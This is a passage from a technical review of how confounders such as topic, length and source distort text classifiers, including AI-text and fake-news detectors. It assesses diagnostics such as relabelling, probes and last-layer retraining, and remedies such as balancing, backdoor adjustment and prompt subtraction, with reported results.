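Relabelling is the easiest way to detect a changed labelling rule. Annotators apply the first corpus's rule to a few hundred texts from the second, and researchers check whether the classifier agrees better with the new labels than with the original ones. If the second corpus has graded labels, such as LIAR's six levels of truthfulness, researchers can also test on only the two extremes. Performance should improve clearly if the main problem is where the compilers divided the scale.

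Statistical tests can help locate a drop in performance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents tests for subgroups in which a changed relation between input and label has caused a large drop. The user sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum drop in advance. But a confounding shift also changes that relation, so only reading the texts can show whether the labelling rule itself is different.

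If performance falls because the new texts are unfamiliar, the classifier should still do well on those that resemble its training data. Cai and colleagues estimate performance on this overlap, as described in the previous section. Choosing a measure of resemblance is difficult. In *Detecting the Machine*, the distance between two generators' texts did not predict how much a detector's performance fell.

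To find out whether the texts contain any signal, researchers train a new classifier on the second corpus, with known confounders balanced, and test it on held-out texts from the same corpus. A score clearly above chance shows that the texts contain some signal. A score at chance is less conclusive, since a larger training set or a better model might succeed. DeFaBel is the best candidate so far for a corpus without signal, because several kinds of model detected almost no sign of deception in it. Poor human performance is weak evidence that signal is absent, since people judge some deceptive hotel reviews at close to chance even though simple word counts separate them well from truthful ones.

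Short texts are the usual example of a weak signal. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that detectors based on how predictable a text is add up evidence token by token, so a short text gives them less evidence. It proposes that they report "not enough text" instead of guessing. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), every detector's ROC-AUC fell as the researchers cut essays from about 300 words to 50, and RoBERTa's fell least. They cut both human and machine-written essays, so a difference in length between the classes probably doesn't explain the fall.

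However, some failures on short texts come from the threshold. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* retrained a Kazakh detector so that brevity predicted the label less well, which halved its false alarms on 50-word passages at the default threshold. Setting a threshold on human passages of that length worked far better. With the new threshold alone, the detector flagged 1.5% of the human passages and caught 79.4% of the machine-written ones, compared with 1.3% and 67.3% when it was also retrained.

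### Refitting the last layer

A classifier may contain good information about the intended property but give it too little weight. The detector in the two-cue example has a useful content cue, but its answers always follow topic. If researchers kept both cues and relearned the weights from data in which topic and authorship are unrelated, topic would get a weight of zero, and accuracy on the reversed data would rise from 23% to 70%.

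Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that this works for real networks. The procedure is:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Remove the classification head and freeze everything below it.
3. Collect held-out examples with equally many in every cell.
4. Train a new head on them, which amounts to logistic regression on the network's existing features.

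Tests of the method used images and text. In Waterbirds, the network has to tell land birds from water birds, and the background is the confounder. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are associated with the label "contradicts", and in CivilComments, mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are associated with the label "toxic". The table gives accuracy in the worst group and average accuracy, with each group weighted in the average by its share of the training data.

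| Dataset | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head | Average, original head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The recovery was much less complete on the two text datasets, where the classifier was a fine-tuned BERT. About half of the gap between the worst group and the average remained on CivilComments, and somewhat less than half on MultiNLI. The remaining errors could mean that BERT's features lack the information, that a linear head cannot extract it, or that some groups are harder than others.

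Other experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues show how far accuracy can underestimate what a network represents. They trained a network on bird images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on images where the two could conflict, but 94% when they replaced the background with plain grey. They also trained networks on pairs of pictures, one above the other, that always indicated the same label. The networks relied on the simpler picture and scored 0% in the worst group. In two of the three versions of this task, a new head could still recover the label from the other picture with high accuracy.

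Successfully refitting the head does not prove that fine-tuning taught the network the property. The pretrained model may already have had the necessary features, which researchers can check by fitting a head to that model without fine-tuning it. The refitted head may also have learned a by-product of the balanced data, so researchers should test it on texts from another source.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated reports that refitting a model's last layer helps even when the new data are as unbalanced as the old. They varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1 in both training and refitting, keeping the amount of data the same. Refitting clearly helped only when its data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were less balanced. To isolate the effect of reweighting,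 researchers should therefore compare a last layer refitted on balanced data with one refitted on the same number of examples with the original association.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that refitting the last layer on medical data improved accuracy in the worst groups, but the models remained susceptible to spurious correlations. A restored score is therefore evidence that the intended features exist, but not that the classifier has stopped using the spurious ones. This diagnosis is impossible on ISOT because some of its cells are empty.

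### What language models represent about authorship

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared what language models represent about a text's authorship with what they answer when asked about it. The study tested six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. The three sets of German test texts each contained human-written texts and AI-generated counterparts: 238 textbook summaries, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 300 chat messages cut to 25 words.

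To measure what the models represent, Laubrock trained linear probes, which are logistic regressions on a model's internal activations, and tested them on texts from sources that were not in the probes' training data. To get the models' direct answers, Laubrock asked each model whether a human or an AI had written the text and compared the probabilities of the two replies. The study also tested classifiers that use only word frequencies, and EditLens, a detector that other researchers had trained on English texts to estimate how much an AI has edited them.

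The table gives ROC-AUC, converted where necessary from d′, which Laubrock uses to measure separation (d′ is √2 times the normal quantile of ROC-AUC). Probe values are medians over all versions of the models, and answer values are medians over the six post-trained models with a plain prompt.

| Method | Textbook summaries | Newspaper segments | Short chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, trained on the same corpus | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 | 0.89 |
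| Probes, trained on the same corpus | 0.996 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| EditLens, trained on English texts | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Direct answers | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The models' activations thus contain ample information about authorship that their answers do not reflect. On the chats, several models favored the answer "AI" more strongly for human messages than for AI messages, which a misplaced threshold cannot cause. Post-training worsened discrimination, as measured by d′, in 14 of 18 comparisons with the same prompt.

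EditLens transferred almost perfectly to the textbook summaries, so the change of language alone does not make it fail. Word frequencies separate the newspaper segments almost perfectly, so its lower score there is not due to a lack of signal. On the chats, word frequencies reach only 0.89, so part of EditLens's drop to 0.57 may come from having only 25 words to work with. The rest could come from unfamiliar texts or from cues that no longer apply.

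Probes need the same scrutiny as any other classifier. For instance, one journalist wrote all the human newspaper articles, so a probe could separate the classes partly by that person's style. As Laubrock notes, a probe also shows only that information is available, not that the model uses it.

A probe can learn the wrong property, as a test on factual statements shows. Laubrock trained probes on statements that a city is in a certain country, and tested them on statements that a city is not in a certain country. In two models without post-training, the probes usually ranked false negated statements above true ones, with ROC-AUCs of 0.18 and 0.16. They had apparently learned whether the city and country belong together, which matches truth only when the statement isn't negated. Probes trained on the negated statements separated true from false perfectly, so the same activations did contain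 the truth of those statements.

### No single marker of authorship

Laubrock also tested probes trained on one genre on another. Probes trained on newspaper segments scored about 0.37 on the chats in most of the model versions tested, so properties that indicated a machine in the news tended to indicate a human in the chats. Probes trained on chats did better on the news, with median scores between 0.60 and 0.73.

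Laubrock found the same reversal after fine-tuning OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 correctly labelled examples of human- and machine-written news. The table compares its answers with those of a version trained on random labels, again as approximate ROC-AUC.

| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Other news from the same sources | over 0.99 | 0.54 |
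| Newspaper segments | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Short chats | 0.34 | 0.44 |

The model trained on correct labels did well on text from generators it had not seen in training, but did worse than chance on chats. It still contained the relevant information, because a probe trained on chats could separate them with a score of about 0.82, compared with 0.84 before fine-tuning. Its answers to individual chats followed the scores of a probe that Laubrock had trained on news (rank correlation 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels). Two classifiers based only on words or characters in the news also ranked the chats in the wrong order, so the reversal comes from the texts rather than from this particular model.

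Laubrock concludes from the transfer between probes that no single direction in the models' activations indicates authorship in every genre. The transfer results are good evidence against a general marker that dominates wherever it occurs. A weaker shared marker could still exist, because a probe gives most weight to whatever best separates its own training texts. Training one probe on several genres and testing it on another would be a better way to find such a marker. The chats are also unusual, since their generators had instructions to write like someone in a private group chat.

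A detector can learn real differences between human and machine writing in one corpus and still fail on another. Those differences may depend on genre. If they do, there is no single property of "machine authorship" that the detector failed to learn.

### Runs that differ only in the random seed

A single fine-tuned model may also be unrepresentative. D'Amour and colleagues took five copies of BERT whose pretraining differed only in the random seed, and fine-tuned each one 20 times on MultiNLI. All 100 classifiers scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on an ordinary test set. They differed far more on HANS, a test in which word overlap no longer predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.07, so choosing the model with the best ordinary test score would not have helped find one that relied less on overlap.

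D'Amour and colleagues call such training underspecified, because the data and the ordinary test do not determine which of many equally good solutions results. They contrast it with a structural conflict, where the most accurate solution for the training data has to use the shortcut. Repeated runs can help distinguish the two. If every run fails to a similar extent, the training data or the method probably favour the shortcut. If some runs succeed, the same data and method can produce a classifier that relies less on the shortcut.

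Even ordinary test scores can be less stable than they were on MultiNLI. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that accuracy on one language task had a variance of 18.2 over five seeds. That is a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so a fall of that size in one run may be noise.

### Good transfer through a shared confounder

Good performance on a second corpus does not show that a classifier learned the intended property either, because the same confounder may predict the label there too.

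Suppose 90% of machine-written texts and 10% of human-written texts in corpus A are long. In corpus B, the shares are 85% and 15%. One detector labels every long text machine-written. Another ignores length and correctly classifies 80% of the texts in each class.

| Test set | Length only | Authorship only |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 90% | 80% |
| Corpus B | 85% | 80% |
| Corpus B, matched for length | 50% | 80% |
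| Corpus B, with the association reversed | 15% | 80% |

The length detector does not detect authorship, but only the last two rows show this. It scores highest on both original corpora, and its small drop from A to B could be mistaken for good generalisation. Adding more corpora would not expose the problem if machine-written texts were longer in all of them, which is plausible when the compilers use similar prompts.

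The same problem affects established benchmarks. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that many tests on new domains do not reverse any correlation from the training data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) shows the consequence with coloured digits. In two groups of images, colour and label were associated in the same direction, and in a third the direction was reversed. The standard methods stayed accurate on the first two groups but did badly on the third, so their accuracy on the first two was weak evidence that they had learned the shape.

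*StoryScope* (2026), a study of detectors of AI-written fiction, provides a good check for length. Human stories in its test set averaged 6,418 words and AI stories 4,523. A classifier that used only length scored 55.9 out of 100, compared with 96.0 for one that used narrative and style. The narrative and style classifier still scored 95.7 on 2,754 stories matched for length, so length explains very little of its success. Because its human stories are longer, such a corpus is also a useful test for detectors trained on data where machine-written texts are longer. However, matching for length would not remove a shared confounder that nobody has thought of.

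### Two readings of a high score

On a strong reading, a high score on held-out texts from the same corpus measures the dataset and not the intended property. Corpora such as ISOT support this reading best, because a classifier can infer the label from the publisher, so even a perfect score is no evidence that it recognises truth. The reading also predicts near-chance results on other corpora, such as those on LIAR or the peer-review detector's on MAGE. Laubrock's reversed probes extend the argument to classifiers that rely on real differences in authorship, since these may have learned only how the differences appear in one genre.

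A more moderate reading is that the classifier has partly learned the property and combines it with shortcuts. The best evidence for this is good performance after researchers balance the suspected confounder, as with the stories in *StoryScope*. Laubrock's news-trained model also did well on textbook summaries, whose genre and generator were both new to it. Refitting supports this reading too, since networks that relied heavily on the background still represented the bird.

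The two readings are compatible, because one concerns what a score can prove and the other concerns what a classifier has learned. A detector may have learned a great deal about authorship even if its original test could not show it. For authorship, evidence from balanced tests and new generators now favours the moderate reading, at least within related genres. For fake news labelled by publisher, the strong reading remains the safer default, since the classifiers audited so far have shown little sign of recognising truth outside their own corpus. For deception, most of the positive results come from corpora that differ in how their compilers obtained sincere and deceptive texts, or in which opinions the writers defend, so the scores will fit either reading until someone balances these factors.

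## Reducing the dependence on the confounder

If developers have recorded the confounder's value for every training text, they can balance the data or correct the classifier's predictions. Without that record, they must rely on assumptions about how the confounder affects the text, and there is much less evidence that this works.

### Balancing the training data

The simplest remedy is to remove the association before training. In the medicine and finance example, the training set has 400 texts in each typical cell (machine-written medicine and human-written finance) and 100 in each of the other two. Down-sampling discards 300 texts from each typical cell, which leaves 100 in every cell. Up-sampling keeps all 1,000 texts and uses each untypical one four times. Developers can get the same effect as up-sampling by multiplying the loss of each text by

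P(Y) × P(Z) / P(Y,Z)

This weight is 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625 for typical texts and 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5 for untypical ones.

Topic then no longer predicts authorship, so the best detector in the two-cue example uses only content. Its accuracy is 70% both on data like the training data and on reversed data, while the ordinary detector's accuracy falls from 77% to 23%.

Down-sampling needs enough texts in the rarest cell. Landeiro and Culotta found it to be one of the two best methods under large shifts when they predicted Twitter users' cities, where all four cells had plenty of users. They also predicted whether film reviews were positive, with horror as the confounder. Only 5% of the positive reviews were about horror films, so making the cells equal in size left little training data, and down-sampling was about ten points less accurate than the other methods.

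### Backdoor adjustment

Backdoor adjustment, a standard correction in causal inference, keeps all the data. Landeiro and Culotta adapted it to text classification:

1. Fit a classifier for P(Y|X,Z), with the confounder as an additional input.
2. Calculate P(Z), the share of each confounder value in the training data.
3. For a new text, calculate P(Y|X,Z=z) once for every possible value z.
4. Average the results, weighted by P(Z):

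P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, Z=z) × P(Z=z), summed over z

The ordinary two-cue detector gives a text with medical vocabulary and a human writing style a 0.59 probability of being machine-written. The adjusted classifier gives it 0.63 with the topic set to medicine, where machines wrote 80% of the training texts, and 0.10 with the topic set to finance, where they wrote 20%. Half the training texts are about each topic, so the adjusted probability is 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.10, or about 0.36, and the detector no longer flags the text. A financial text in the same style also gets 0.36, because vocabulary doesn't affect the probability once the topic is set.

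The ordinary detector in effect averages the same two numbers, but it gives medicine a weight of 0.92 because the vocabulary suggests that topic. Backdoor adjustment replaces this weight, P(Z|X), with P(Z), and the correction depends on this replacement. Landeiro and Culotta also tested a classifier that predicts the label and the confounder together and then sums the probabilities over the confounder. That sum is the ordinary P(Y|X), so it does not correct for the confounder, and under large shifts this classifier was up to 30 points less accurate than the best adjusted one.

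The classifier is logistic regression on the words in a text, plus one input for each of the confounder's two values. The input for the text's own value is set to a number v, and the other to zero. Training penalises large weights, and a larger v lets a small weight have a large effect, so the classifier relies more on the added inputs and less on words correlated with the confounder. When the confounder was gender and 90% of the New Yorkers in the training data were men, the weights of words such as "makeup" and "bestie" fell almost to zero, while those of "brooklyn" and "dodgers" fell only a little.

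With v = 10, adjustment raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points under the largest shifts between city and gender, but lowered it by about 2 points when there was no shift. Most of the gain depended on the larger v, because accuracy with v = 1 was about 15 points lower under large shifts. Developers can choose v by resampling the training data to simulate many shifts, then taking the value that maximizes mean F1 minus its standard deviation.

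### When adjustment does harm

Adjusting for the wrong variable can lower accuracy. Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether Yelp reviews were positive while correcting for two confounders at once. Correcting for the type of business and its location raised F1 by up to 15% relative to ordinary logistic regression. When they replaced location with the reviewer's gender, correcting for the type of business still helped, but the adjusted classifier did slightly worse than ordinary logistic regression when the link between label and gender changed.

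A classifier trained to predict gender from these reviews reached an F1 of only 0.64, so the sentiment classifier had probably never relied on gender much. This fits the formula for omitted-variable bias described earlier. If the confounder is barely associated with the text, there is almost nothing to correct, and the extra inputs only encourage overfitting. Before adjusting, it is therefore useful to check whether a classifier can predict the confounder from the text.

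Adjustment also helps less when the confounder is recorded with errors. In one test on the Twitter data, it raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.82 when gender was recorded correctly, and the gain shrank as Landeiro and Culotta made more of the records wrong.

Adjustment can also reduce accuracy if the association becomes stronger. In the experiment on drug abuse in clinical notes described earlier, Ding and colleagues found that adjustment lowered average precision by 0.01 to 0.02 after such a shift. When the shift went the other way, adjustment raised average precision by 0.02 to 0.04 for word features and by 0.04 to 0.06 for vectors from Sentence-BERT.

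These results are for logistic regression, and adjustment seems to work less well when developers fine-tune a whole language model. Tan and colleagues tried adjustment with BERT on five tasks, and it scored below ordinary training on three. For drug abuse, its accuracy on reversed data in the worse source was 52%, compared with 83% for ordinary training. The comparison is not quite fair, because they tuned ordinary training but used default settings for adjustment. Those settings also include no penalty on large weights, and it was this penalty that made the added inputs displace gender-related words in logistic regression.

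### Methods that change the training objective

Other methods use the recorded confounder to change what training rewards.

Group-robust training (Group DRO) minimises the loss in whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. It does this by giving more weight to groups where the classifier does badly.

Adversarial removal trains a second network to predict the confounder from the classifier's internal representation of a text. The classifier is trained to predict the label while making the second network's predictions inaccurate. In a conditional version, the second network also receives the label, so the classifier doesn't have to remove information about the confounder that can be inferred from the label alone.

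Invariant risk minimisation learns features for which the same final layer is optimal in every environment, for example in every source. Last-layer reweighting uses the refitting procedure described earlier to reduce the dependence on the confounder rather than to test for it. LISA blends pairs of training examples that have the same label but different sources, or the same source but different labels.

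Several of these methods can fail even in the two-cue example, depending on how developers define the groups. If the groups are the two topics, group-robust training favors keeping the topic cue, because the ordinary detector is 77% accurate in each topic and content alone is 70% accurate in each. Training favors dropping the cue when the groups are the four combinations of topic and label, because the ordinary detector classifies only 5% of texts correctly in its worst combinations, compared with 70% for content alone.

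Invariant risk minimisation has a similar problem if the environments are the two topics. Among texts whose style indicates a machine, 90% of the medical ones are machine-written but only 37% of the financial ones, so no rule based on style alone is optimal in both topics. A rule that also uses the topic is optimal in both if it recognises the topic perfectly. The method therefore needs environments in which the link between topic and authorship varies in strength, as in the experiments with coloured digits.

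### A comparison of 18 training methods

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with ordinary training and 17 alternatives. For each method and task, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. They then repeated the training with five random seeds, using the same samples of texts for every method. The table gives accuracy in the worse group after the association was reversed. The "source tasks" average covers the first three columns, and the "other tasks" average covers the three tasks described earlier in which the confounder is not the source.

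| Method | Drug abuse | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average, source tasks | Average, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% | 38% |
| Down-sampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% | 62% |
| Up-sampling | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% | 56% |
| LISA | 87% | 42% | 56% | 62% | 60% |
| Last-layer reweighting | 85% | 35% | 58% | 60% | 52% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% | 42% |
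| Group-robust training | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% | 38% |
| Adversarial removal | 85% | 36% | 52% | 57% | 34% |
| Adversarial removal, conditional | 87% | 37% | 45% | 56% | 38% |

The methods missing from the table averaged between 56% and 58% on the source tasks. Most individual results have standard deviations of 2 to 6 points, so small differences between methods mean little. However, down-sampling and up-sampling beat ordinary training on all six tasks, which makes the lead of these balancing methods harder to dismiss. LISA and last-layer reweighting, which come next, also use balanced data in some form. Tan and colleagues cite work suggesting that LISA's gains may come from implicit balancing rather than blending.

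The way groups are defined partly explains the weak results elsewhere. Tan and colleagues define the groups for group-robust training by the confounder's value, and this version fails in the two-cue example. The conditional form of adversarial removal imposes the right requirement for tasks where the label affects the text, but it did no better than the ordinary form on the source tasks.

Tuning may have put these methods at a further disadvantage. The validation data had the same association as the training data, so the search tended to select settings that left the shortcut in place. One method, CAD, penalises internal representations that reveal the source. The search covered penalty weights of up to 100, but the selected weight was 0.001 or less in all six tasks, which nearly switches the penalty off. Balancing has no such weight to tune. Tuning on balanced validation data would therefore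 make the comparison fairer to the other methods, and developers who have recorded the confounder can easily construct such data.

Balancing helped mostly by removing a difference in scores between groups. On the source tasks, down-sampling raised average precision from 0.69 to 0.76 when Tan and colleagues pooled the groups, but average precision within groups went from 0.74 to 0.73. On the other tasks, the pooled value rose from 0.51 to 0.71, while the value within groups stayed at 0.69. Down-sampled models were thus no better at ranking texts from the same source, but they no longer gave one source higher scores than the other. If developers know the source of each new text and have some labelled examples, setting a separate threshold for each source might give much of the same improvement.

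### Why discarding data can help

Down-sampling did at least as well as up-sampling on every task, although it used only about 40% of the data. For drug abuse, that is roughly 520 notes instead of 1,300. This result needs explaining because more data normally helps.

A network can use a shortcut where it works and memorise the exceptions. After up-sampling, the medicine and finance training set still contains only 200 different exceptions, and the network sees each one four times, which makes them easier to memorise. It still mislabels new untypical texts. After down-sampling, a network that relied on topic would have to memorise half of its training set, so the shortcut is less useful. Tan and colleagues cite experiments in which down-sampling the common groups worked for very large networks but giving more weight to the rare ones did not.

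Pretrained models also lose less performance when data is discarded, because they already have useful features before fine-tuning starts. Logistic regression on words learns only from the labelled texts, which may be one reason its performance fell more with down-sampling on the film reviews. Very small samples reduce any model's performance, though, and balancing cannot add variety to a cell that contains only a few texts.

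### Subtracting a confounder from a prompt

Sheng and colleagues propose a method that leaves the language model itself unchanged. They use soft prompts, which are sequences of trainable vectors placed before the text, in the same numerical form as the model's representation of words. In the main experiments, the model is GPT-2 and the prompt has 100 vectors. The procedure is:

1. Train the prompt to predict the label, and record how its numbers changed.
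2. Train a second change to the prompt that predicts the confounder from the same texts.
3. Subtract a multiple of the second change from the trained prompt.

The method relies on the two changes acting nearly independently, so that removing one leaves the other intact. Ordinary training tends to mix them, so the hybrid version learns the second change from the already trained prompt, using a linear approximation of the model around that point. The approximation separates the two changes better, but it would make the label harder to learn, so step 1 uses the full model.

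The table gives average precision when the test alpha is the reciprocal of the training alpha. "Plain" subtraction uses the full model for both changes and starts both from the untrained prompt.

| Task | Plain, training alpha 0.2 | Hybrid, training alpha 0.2 | Plain, training alpha 5 | Hybrid, training alpha 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Death in hospital | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
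| Hate speech | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Toxic comments | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Product reviews | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The hybrid version helped most with hate speech and toxic comments after training at an alpha of 0.2. Product reviews left little room for improvement, and predictions of death stayed close to chance. At a training alpha of 5, the results for drug abuse and hate speech had standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.18 over five seeds, so the gains on those two tasks could be due to random variation. A third version, which uses the linear approximation for both changes, scored slightly higher than the hybrid on three of the five tasks at that alpha.

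Sheng and colleagues also compared the hybrid with five established methods, including group-robust training and last-layer reweighting, and it did better on nearly all tasks. They did not include down-sampling or up-sampling, the strongest methods in the comparison by Tan and colleagues. Prompt subtraction is therefore promising when retraining the model would take too much compute, but nobody has shown that it works better than balancing the data used to train the prompt.

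Subtraction does not always remove information about the confounder. For drug abuse and hate speech, a simple classifier could still predict the source from GPT-2's internal representation after subtraction, but the source had less influence on GPT-2's answer. For deaths in hospital, the representation contained less information about the patient's sex.

### When nobody has recorded the confounder

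Some methods are designed to find the untypical texts without a record of the confounder. Just Train Twice trains a classifier briefly, then trains again with more weight on the texts the first classifier got wrong. If the first classifier relies on topic, most of the texts it misclassifies will be untypical. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, the method averaged 58% on the source tasks and 38% on the others, almost the same as ordinary training. A text can also be misclassified because it is hard or mislabeled, and giving such texts more weight does not reduce the dependence on the confounder.

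*Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) represents each text twice, once with a frozen copy of the pretrained model and once with the fine-tuned model. The method learns a stable component that is similar in both representations, and a second component from the model's lowest layer, which should capture surface cues. To classify a text, it combines the text's stable component with the surface components of 20 other texts from the same batch and averages the predictions. This resembles the averaging step in backdoor adjustment, with surface cues in place of a recorded confounder.

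The method depends on three main assumptions:

- the two representations share only what causes the label
- surface cues affect the label only through the stable component
- a shift leaves the causes of the label unchanged.

The first assumption is doubtful for a confounder such as topic. A pretrained model probably represents topic well both before and after fine-tuning, so topic could end up in the stable component. The method also assumes that the text causes the label, which is reasonable when the labels are annotators' ratings but not when they are authorship or deception.

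In one experiment, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict whether reviews were positive, after inserting strings such as "amazon.xxx" that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The table gives F1 at different levels of this agreement in the test data. Weight averaging, which averages the network's weights from several points in training, does not use a confounder.

| Method | 90% agreement | 50% agreement | 10% agreement |
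|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| Weight averaging | 91.3 | 69.6 | 47.4 |
| Causal fine-tuning | 90.6 | 70.1 | 49.2 |
| Causal fine-tuning, two identical representations | 91.2 | 64.4 | 37.2 |

The last row indicates that the method's gain comes from comparing the two representations. But the method recovers only about a fifth of the loss at 10% agreement, and plain weight averaging recovers nearly as much. In another experiment, where common words such as "and" and "the" carried the false cue, weight averaging did better on Amazon reviews, scoring 59.8 to causal fine-tuning's 56.4. Causal fine-tuning overtook it only when Yu and colleagues made the cue four or eight times stronger, and then by about one point or less at 10% agreement. Inserted strings are also an easier case than topic or writing style, because nothing in pretraining would lead the model to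 encode them as part of a review's meaning.

### Using a proxy for the confounder

A proxy is a recorded variable that depends on the confounder. For example, the name of the website section in which an article appeared could be a proxy for its topic. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, show when a single proxy S is enough to recover an unrecorded Z. Their method starts from the equation

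P(S|X) = Σ P(S|Z=z) × P(Z=z|X), summed over z

The left side can be learned from the data, and the method searches for two factors on the right that reproduce it. Many pairs would fit, so singling out the right one requires assumptions. The proxy must be independent of the text once Z is known. A website section would violate this if its editors had a recognisable style of their own. The proxy must also have at least as many values as Z, and no value of Z may have a proxy distribution that is a mixture of the other values' distributions. For every value of Z, some texts must almost certainly have that value.

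Next, the method trains a separate predictor for each value of Z. On new data, it estimates how common each value has become and reweights the predictors to match. In tests on census data, this raised accuracy from 55% to 66% at predicting long commutes, but only from 75.5% to 75.8% at predicting whether people had moved house.

Prashant and colleagues address a change in P(Z) with P(Y|Z) held constant, so their full method does not solve confounding shift. If machines go from writing 80% of medical texts to writing 20%, the predictor for medical texts will be wrong, and changing its weight will not correct it. Developers could still use the first stage to estimate Z for every training text and then balance the data. Nobody has tested this on text, and errors in the estimates would leave part of the association between Y and Z in place.

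### Larger models and other classifiers

A better pretrained model may recognise both the intended property and the confounder more reliably. Sentence-BERT may be an example. Its vectors had the steepest slope on clinical notes in the comparison described earlier, but Ding and colleagues found that they also gave the highest average precision when the association was favourable.

Sheng and colleagues tested prompt subtraction on three sizes of the Qwen3 model. With plain subtraction, average precision over the drug-abuse and hate-speech tasks was 0.82 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.81 for the one with 1.7 billion and 0.91 for the one with 8 billion. The hybrid version raised the scores of the two smaller models to about 0.84 but made no difference to the largest model's score. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, did better than both smaller Qwen models in several settings. These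 scores are averages over many shifts, so the largest model may be better at the tasks rather than less dependent on the source. The results do not show how the much larger models that are now common would behave.

Freezing the pretrained model does not prevent dependence on the confounder either. In the experiment with inserted source names, Yu and colleagues also froze BERT and trained only a new last layer. This classifier's F1 at 10% agreement was 15.3, compared with 37.8 after full fine-tuning. The frozen features probably contained less information about sentiment than the fine-tuned ones, which made the inserted name relatively more useful.

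A generative classifier learns P(X|Y), the probability of a text given each label, and uses Bayes' rule to find the more likely label. Switching to a generative classifier does not by itself remove a confounder. In the two-cue example, 80% of the machine-written training texts are medical, so a generative classifier would also treat medical vocabulary as a sign of machine authorship. It would give each text the same score that the ordinary detector does.

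If the confounder is recorded, however, a generative classifier can learn P(X|Y,Z) for each cell. Developers can then insert any joint distribution of Y and Z without retraining. With four equal cells, the medical text in a human style gets a probability of 0.30, which is what its style alone justifies. But modelling whole texts is harder than predicting a label, and Landeiro and Culotta note that direct prediction has lower error when there are enough training examples.

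Detectors that use a language model's probabilities without labelled training texts cannot learn a confounder from a biased training set. They can still depend on cues whose link to the label reverses, as Fast-DetectGPT did on the literary imitations in Gao and colleagues' 2025 experiments.

### What removing the confounder costs

The most direct drawback of removing the topic cue is that accuracy falls while the old association lasts, by 7 points in the two-cue example. A developer who is confident that the association will continue has no reason to remove the cue.

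Developers can sometimes recover the lost accuracy by using the confounder explicitly. If they know each new text's topic and the current share s of machine-written texts in that topic, they can add ln(s / (1 − s)) to the log-odds from a detector trained on balanced data. They can update s when the share changes, whereas an ordinary detector's weights still reflect the share in its training data.

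Balancing, like resampled experiments, is limited by rare cells, the combinations of label and confounder value with few texts. This is especially a problem when the confounder has many values. Up-sampling keeps the rest of the data but repeats the few texts in the rarest cell many times. For several confounders, Landeiro and Culotta suggest estimating P(Z) as if the confounders were independent, or from pairs of them. This makes the averaging step feasible, but the classifier still has to learn P(Y|X,Z) from the available texts.

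Balancing a continuous confounder such as length requires dividing it into bands, which is as imperfect here as it is in resampling. Backdoor adjustment can in principle use length as a number and average the predictions over the lengths in the training data, but the classifier then has to predict labels for unlikely combinations, such as a 2,000-word text treated as if it had 50 words. Tan and colleagues regard continuous confounders as an open problem.

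The hardest case is a confounder that overlaps with the intended property. If language models write longer answers than people, length is evidence of authorship, but a detector trained on texts balanced by length cannot use it. A publisher's record is also evidence of whether its next article is true. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate the features of a text that indicate the label from those that indicate the confounder. Developers then have to decide which evidence the classifier should use, and they need training texts from which it can learn to do so. No training method can supply those texts for ISOT, where all the true articles come from Reuters. The compilers would have to add true articles from other publishers and false ones in the style of a news agency.
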